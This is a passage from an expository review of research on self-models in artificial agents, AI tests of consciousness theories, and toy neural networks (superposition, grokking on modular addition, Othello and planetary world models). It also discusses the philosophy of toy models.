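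A probe can show that information is present but not that the agent uses it. Immertreu and colleagues did not alter the probed activity to see whether an agent would behave as if it were somewhere else, though they propose this for future work. Phua's lesions show that an agent depends on a component, without showing that it would have developed such a component by itself. A study that first found a learned representation and then disrupted it would address both problems.

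The results also fall short of what Damasio's theory describes. An agent's position is as much a fact about the room as about the agent, and Immertreu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated a model of the self from a model of the world. In Damasio's theory, the self-model represents the condition of the body, but these agents had no hunger, injuries or other bodily state to monitor as part of their task. Immertreu and colleagues suggest adding such states and say their findings are not evidence of consciousness.

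### Whether being programmed matters

Some researchers think it is unreasonable to dismiss a result because a programmer built in its cause. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test for feelings in animals called hedonic place preference. An animal passes if it keeps returning to a place where it received a drug such as cocaine, which gives pleasure but meets no nutritional need. Zebrafish pass this test. Researchers informally polled at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu chose it as the most compelling single test of consciousness in a non-human agent.

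Solms and colleagues are developing an agent that has to satisfy three separate needs to "survive". It has to infer the condition of its simulated body and surroundings from limited signals. They predict that it would pass the test. If signals that used to accompany relief from a need appeared in a place that no longer provided it, the agent would mistakenly infer that relief was near and keep going back. They have not reported running this experiment.

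They expect critics to object that such an agent would only have a hijacked reward signal that its programmers put there. They reply that human addiction also involves a hijacked reward signal, and that evolution programmed people too. If experiences counted only when they arose without any mechanism or program, human experiences would not count either.

This is a good reply to the claim that a programmed agent cannot have feelings, but it does not make a built-in result better evidence for a theory. If programmers design an agent to mistake false signals for relief, it will predictably return to those signals whether or not it feels anything. Solms and colleagues accept that passing the test is not enough, because an agent with a faulty sensor could also pass, without feeling anything, until it ran out of fuel. They would judge their agent by its mechanism, and argue that uncertainty about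 its own needs could give it a subjective point of view. A critic who doubts that this mechanism produces feeling would therefore learn little from the agent's behaviour.

### Looking for features that were not put in

In *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, Dror, Bergerbest and Salti (2025) argue that researchers should use artificial systems to test theories instead of only asking whether the systems are conscious. Most research on consciousness compares people in conscious and unconscious states, so the resulting theories may describe features peculiar to human brains and are difficult to extend even to animals with very different nervous systems. Artificial agents would be a harder test of whether a theory is general, and researchers can change an agent's memory, body and independence in ways that would be impossible or unethical in an animal.

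The "dual-resolution" framework proposes two conditions that a system must meet to be conscious. It must be an individual, meaning that it maintains itself, carries information from its past into its future and has some independence from its surroundings. It must also continually interpret new input in light of its own history. The framework defines individuality by the flow of information, without reference to cells or metabolism, so a machine could qualify. Ordinary chatbots do not qualify under this framework, because they respond to the preceding text but do not maintain themselves over time. Agents that learn by trial and error in a simulated world come closer, but designers usually set their goals and boundaries.

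Dror and colleagues recognise that this could become circular. If consciousness means meeting the two conditions, any machine that meets them is conscious by definition, and building one would show nothing. They therefore propose building a machine that meets the two conditions, then looking for features of consciousness that nobody designed into it.

One such feature is a sense of where the body ends. In a proposed experiment, agents with lasting memories and internal states that need upkeep would live among hazards, movable objects and opportunities for self-repair. Both an agent's own actions and the environment would sometimes disturb its body. An agent that found the effects of its own actions less surprising, and reacted more strongly to outside disturbances, would have developed a working boundary between itself and the world. The researchers would then introduce tools to see whether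 the agent began to treat them as part of its body.

Dror and colleagues say that failing to find a boundary would be evidence that their two conditions are not sufficient. But they describe the conditions only as necessary, so the framework could still be correct. A positive result would also be ambiguous, because any agent that learns to predict the effects of its movements will find those effects less surprising, whether or not it has a point of view.

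The agent's design would also contribute more to some of the proposed markers than to others. An agent whose internal states need upkeep already has a reason to protect its body, so protective behaviour would be only weak evidence that something new had emerged. Treating a tool as part of the body would be stronger evidence, provided the agent had never been rewarded for it.

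## Small neural networks as toy models of machine cognition

Researchers also train very small neural networks on simple tasks to learn how larger networks represent and process information. They choose the task and the network's general design, but training sets the connection strengths, or weights, so the mechanism that develops can surprise them. In three well-known examples from 2022 and 2023, one network stores more concepts than it has neurons, another learns to add numbers as if on a clock face, and a third learns the legal moves of the board game Othello without ever seeing a board. Researchers have since looked for the same mechanisms in large language models.

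### More concepts than neurons

In a large network, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the network hard to interpret. One possible reason is that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a small network to test whether a network can do this. They use "feature" for a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a picture of a dog, and "superposition" for the storage of more features than the network has dimensions.

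The network squeezes a list of n feature values, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then tries to recover the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights that gives each feature a direction in the m-dimensional space. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the direction in which it stored it. The biases, b, are fixed adjustments, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, a measure of error:

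L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the loss covers many random inputs. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five features of varying importance and only two dimensions, the result depends on the features' sparsity.

| How often each feature is absent | What the network stores |
|---|---|
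| Never | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | The four most important features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions |
| 90% of the time | All five features, as a pentagon |

Two features that share one dimension, with weights of 1 and −1, show why rarity matters. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.6, then h is 0.6 and the outputs are ReLU(0.6) = 0.6 and ReLU(−0.6) = 0, both correct. If both features are present, with values of 0.6 and 0.5, then h is only 0.1 and the outputs are 0.1 and 0, so the network loses most of the information about both.

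Suppose the two features are equally important and each is present a fraction p of the time. Sharing the dimension gives an average loss of p²/3. The network could instead store the first feature perfectly and always output the average value of the second, for a loss of p/3 − p²/4. The loss from sharing is four times as large when both features are always present (0.333 against 0.083), but only about a quarter as large when each is present 20% of the time (0.013 against 0.057). Sharing gives the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7.

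ReLU is essential to this. Without it, the second output would be −0.6 instead of 0 whenever the first feature appeared alone. A network without ReLU never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. In the pentagon, a feature at full strength produces a false signal of about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two features. ReLU removes the negative signals, and a slightly negative bias reduces the positive ones.

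The best arrangement can change abruptly. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five equally important features about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the rare feature. They also trained networks with 400 features in 30 dimensions and calculated how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The values clustered at certain fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Several of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem of how electric charges that repel one another settle on a sphere.

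Elhage and colleagues built in the conditions that make superposition worthwhile by choosing rare, independent features and an output that discards negative numbers, but they discovered the geometric shapes that the features formed. They suspect that this geometry is partly peculiar to the toy model, and they found it very unclear which of their results would apply to real networks.

### Superposition in larger networks

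Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same model on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were present on average. Narrow networks ignored some of the features completely, even though no feature was more common or more useful than another. As the width m increased, the networks stored more features until they stored all of them. The theory of Guo and colleagues implies that the width needed to store every feature grows roughly in proportion to

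A × ln(n/A)

where A is the average number of features present. For their network this comes to about 265, and for one with 100 features present it would be about 460, with the actual width differing by a constant factor. Well above the critical width, doubling the width halves the loss. Well below it, extra width helps very little.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) extends the toy model to explain why language models' loss falls steadily as they grow. The explanation is plausible, but a matching curve is weak evidence by itself, because other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

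More direct evidence comes from studies, cited by Guo and colleagues, that extracted millions of feature directions from the internal activity of language models, far more than those models have dimensions. Such studies typically use sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's activity from a few directions at a time, chosen from a large collection. This method assumes that features are rare and correspond to directions, so it would probably find many directions even if the model organised some of its information differently. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to measure how much superposition a network contains, and checks the measure on the toy model, where the arrangement of features can be read directly from the weights.

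### Learning to add on a clock

A network that gives correct answers may have learned a rule or memorised its examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) investigated this with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Their numbers wrapped around at 113, so 100 + 50 made 37. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

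The trained network turns numbers into angles. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113, and does the same for b. It then combines them according to two identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This is equivalent to turning a dial by a and then by b. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score based on

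cos(w(a + b − c))

The cosine is 1 for the correct answer and less than 1 for every other answer, but the difference can be very small at a single frequency. With k = 1, for example, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −1.97.

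Nanda and colleagues found this method by examining the network's weights and activity. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

They then removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, compared with about 4.73 for random guessing. These results are hard to explain unless the network adds by rotation, which nobody had programmed it to do.

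### Memorising first

This network first memorised its examples and then learned the rule. Early in training it answered every training sum correctly but did badly on new ones. After around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose quickly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of sudden late improvement in 2022, and researchers call it grokking.

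Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them in earlier versions. They measured how well each version did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on its training sums without them.

| Phase | Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | The network learned the training sums without the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The trigonometric method developed, but accuracy on new sums stayed low |
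| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers faded, and accuracy on new sums rose sharply |

Training included weight decay, which constantly pushes a network towards smaller weights. This favoured the trigonometric method, which needs smaller weights than memorising the answers does. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never grokked. When they had enough training data, they improved on old and new sums at the same time.

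Accuracy on new sums barely improved for 8,000 epochs while the network was developing the rule. Nanda and colleagues suggest that other sudden improvements in neural networks may have gradual causes too. But they could not predict when the improvement would come, and their measures depend on knowing the network's final method.

Another network might also solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changes to the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms, and argues that one abstract algorithm underlies them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the frequencies arise from random starting weights through a lottery in which some features begin with an advantage.

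### Addition in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the same method in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models added two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the best model was right 98% of the time.

Inside the models, numbers lie roughly on a helix. One direction represents a number's size, while positions on four circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The numbers 7, 17 and 27, for example, share a position on the circle that repeats every 10, so that circle gives the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add two numbers by combining their positions, as the small transformer does.

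To test whether the models use the helix, researchers gave a model a sum with the wrong first number and then replaced its internal activity for that number. Inserting the model's real activity for the right number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. A helix fitted to that activity raised it by 7.21, and a general-purpose compression of the same size raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition. It did worse than the compression on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably also represent numbers in other ways.

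Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that one model's activity after the equals sign fits a helix for the answer. Researchers disagree more about how the layers in between produce it. In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues claimed that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each carried out by particular neurons, rather than a single algorithm. Studying the small transformer showed researchers what to look for in language models, but only experiments on the language models themselves could provide evidence that they add in the same way.

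### A board the network never saw

A network that learns to predict sequences might learn only which items tend to follow which, or it might form an internal model of whatever produces the sequences. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of many discs.

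"Emergent World Representations" trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares, in the order the players filled them, and learned to predict the next one without being given the rules or told that there was a board. After training, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The paper also trained a network without any games that opened on square C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. That network still made illegal choices only 0.02% of the time, which memorising whole games could not explain.

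Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activity, was wrong at least 20% of the time. A more flexible, nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on a network with random weights, so the probe was not working out the board by itself.

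They also tested whether the network used this information, which the work on agents in NetHack had not done. They altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, against 2.68 when the activity was left alone. For boards that could never occur in a legal game, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network's moves therefore depended on its internal representation of the board, even in positions unlike any it had seen.

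Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read the board from the network's activity. A linear probe that classified discs as black or white was right about 75% of the time, but one that classified them by whether they belonged to the player about to move was right up to 99.6% of the time. The network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", labels that swap every turn. The researchers could change a disc on this internal board just by adding one direction to the network's activity, which left an average of 0.10 errors per board.

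The internal board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses simpler methods once few squares are empty, though altering the internal board still changed its moves late in the game.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested the finding on other language models and interprets the results as further support. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on pairs of games. When the rules differed, a probe trained on one game could alter the internal board of the other almost as well as that game's own probe. In another pair, the rules were the same but one game scrambled the names of the squares. A single rotation aligned the directions for the two internal boards almost exactly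 (a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions), so the networks had learned something more abstract than patterns in the names of squares.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong laws

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, set a more demanding test. They examined how a network learns a new task from a few examples, rather than looking inside it. They gave every possible Othello board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the network briefly on a small set of labelled games. If the network relies on the board when it generalises, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and often different labels to games that reach different boards.

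The Othello transformer did no better than an untrained network of the same design, scoring 0.703 against 0.708 for agreement on identical boards and 0.624 against 0.843 for telling different boards apart. It tended to treat two boards alike if they had the same legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained models to write out the whole board, the models often made errors that left the legal moves unchanged.

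This result is compatible with the earlier ones. A network can use its internal board to predict moves and still rely on something else when it learns a different task. Chawla and colleagues call an internal representation a "world model" if someone could reconstruct the state of the world from it, and the Othello network has one by this definition. Vafa and colleagues require a network to generalise according to that state, and the Othello network fails their test. Training rewarded the network only for legal moves, so it did little to make the network rely on the whole board.

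They found a similar gap in physics. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), did not include the distance. A comparison model given the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

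### Kepler's model and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Even after training on 20 billion of these words, its internal map of space was too blurred for it to calculate a force that depends on distance.

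Liu and colleagues made three changes. First, they used ordinary continuous coordinates, which Vafa and colleagues had tried and found less accurate. Second, they added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors did not build up from one prediction to the next. With these two changes, the transformer learned to fit an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continue the curve, in line with Johannes Kepler's description of orbits.

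The third change was to let the network see only the most recent positions. In Newton's mechanics, two are enough when the time step Δt is short:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)Δt² / |r(t)|³

Here r(t) is the planet's position relative to the Sun, G is the gravitational constant and M is the Sun's mass. With this limit, the network developed internal representations of the force.

The researchers already knew that Newton's laws need only recent positions, so the network did not discover this. But restricting its input to recent positions gave it no information about gravity or how gravity weakens with distance, so the network had to learn those from the data. The failure that Vafa and colleagues found was therefore not a general limitation of transformers. Their broader point still holds, because an accurate forecast does not show whether a network is continuing an ellipse or calculating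 a force.

### World models in language models

Researchers still disagree about whether large language models have world models, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that models trained to predict the next word lack world models in principle. *From Tokens to States* (2026) takes the opposite view, citing the Othello network and a study by Gurnee and Tegmark in which linear probes read geographical locations and dates from the language model Llama-2.

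Those probes do not show that Llama-2 would use a map to answer a new question about places. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) discusses an argument that such representations may not be accessible when a model makes later predictions. As the title indicates, showing a model a few worked examples can lead it to use these representations. If so, a model that fails a new task may still have a world model, since a different prompt might have produced a better answer.

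### Changing one thing at a time

Ziming Liu, who led the reply on planetary orbits, wrote a blog post in February 2026, *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, on how to connect toy networks with real ones. He points out that physicists cannot choose the laws that produce their data, whereas AI researchers can simplify the network, the data, both or neither, which gives four regimes.

| | Simple data | Complex data |
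|---|---|---|
| **Simple network** | Most theory of machine learning | Traditional science, which fits simple models to complicated observations |
| **Complex network** | Controlled tasks for large language models | Mainstream modern AI |

Liu calls everything except mainstream AI a toy model. This is much broader than Reutlinger and colleagues' definition, since a language model with billions of parameters is not extremely simple even when it adds two small numbers. The table is useful because it shows that one can get from a toy to a real system by making either the network or the data more complex.

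Critics often object that a toy network and a real one may behave alike for different reasons. Liu responds by building a series of intermediate systems, changing one feature at a time. If the behaviour changes, the step at which it changes helps to explain the difference. In one project, a student tried to reproduce an image generator's odd behaviour by training a small network on points in a plane. The behaviour appeared, but nobody could tell whether it had the same cause. Liu suggested keeping the large network and reducing its training data to ten pictures.

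Researchers studying addition have not yet followed this advice. The small transformer and the language models differ in size, training data and the kind of addition they do, so their circular representations could have different origins. Researchers could train a small transformer on ordinary addition, then a larger one, then one also trained on text, and check at each stage whether the model still uses the same method.

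Changing one thing at a time can miss effects that appear only when several things change together, and the largest models differ greatly from any toy model. Physicists can rely on the Ising model for exact numbers because the renormalisation group identifies which details do not matter. Neural networks have no equivalent, so researchers have to test each step away from the toy model by experiment. Liu expects the step to complex data to be the hardest, because it requires understanding the data themselves.

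### Large networks as toy models

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that even the complicated networks scientists use to study the world function much like toy models, because they refer to real phenomena but idealise them heavily. For example, one network that detects skin cancer learned from photographs shrunk to 299 × 299 pixels, and its internal calculations look nothing like the growth of a tumour.

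Sullivan argues that scientists can learn from such networks despite this lack of resemblance. She draws on Nguyen's view that a model can be accurate if people interpret it properly. For example, when the network classifies a particular mole as cancerous, a scientist might conclude only that certain differences in pigment indicate a susceptibility to cancer. For readers who reject Nguyen's view, she adds that a network can at least provide a how-possibly explanation, as many philosophers say Schelling's checkerboard does. To explain how something actually happens, scientists need evidence from outside the network that the patterns it uses are connected to real causes.

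A large network is harder to interpret than Schelling's checkerboard model. Anyone can see which rule moves the agents, but scientists first have to find out which patterns the skin cancer network relies on. Their methods for doing this are also simplified models, and may leave out or distort important features of the network.

Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, discusses simplified surrogate models, such as a short list of rules that approximates the decisions of an opaque network. He notes that, unlike toy models in science, these surrogates represent another model rather than a phenomenon in the world. A bank customer might use one to understand why a program refused a loan, even if the factors it used have little to do with what causes people to default.

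The small networks that add numbers or play Othello also help people understand other networks, but they are not surrogates in Páez's sense. A researcher can check a surrogate, such as a list of rules, by counting how often it agrees with the network it approximates. The superposition model does not approximate any particular network, so researchers can find out whether it applies to a language model only by looking for the same mechanism inside that model.
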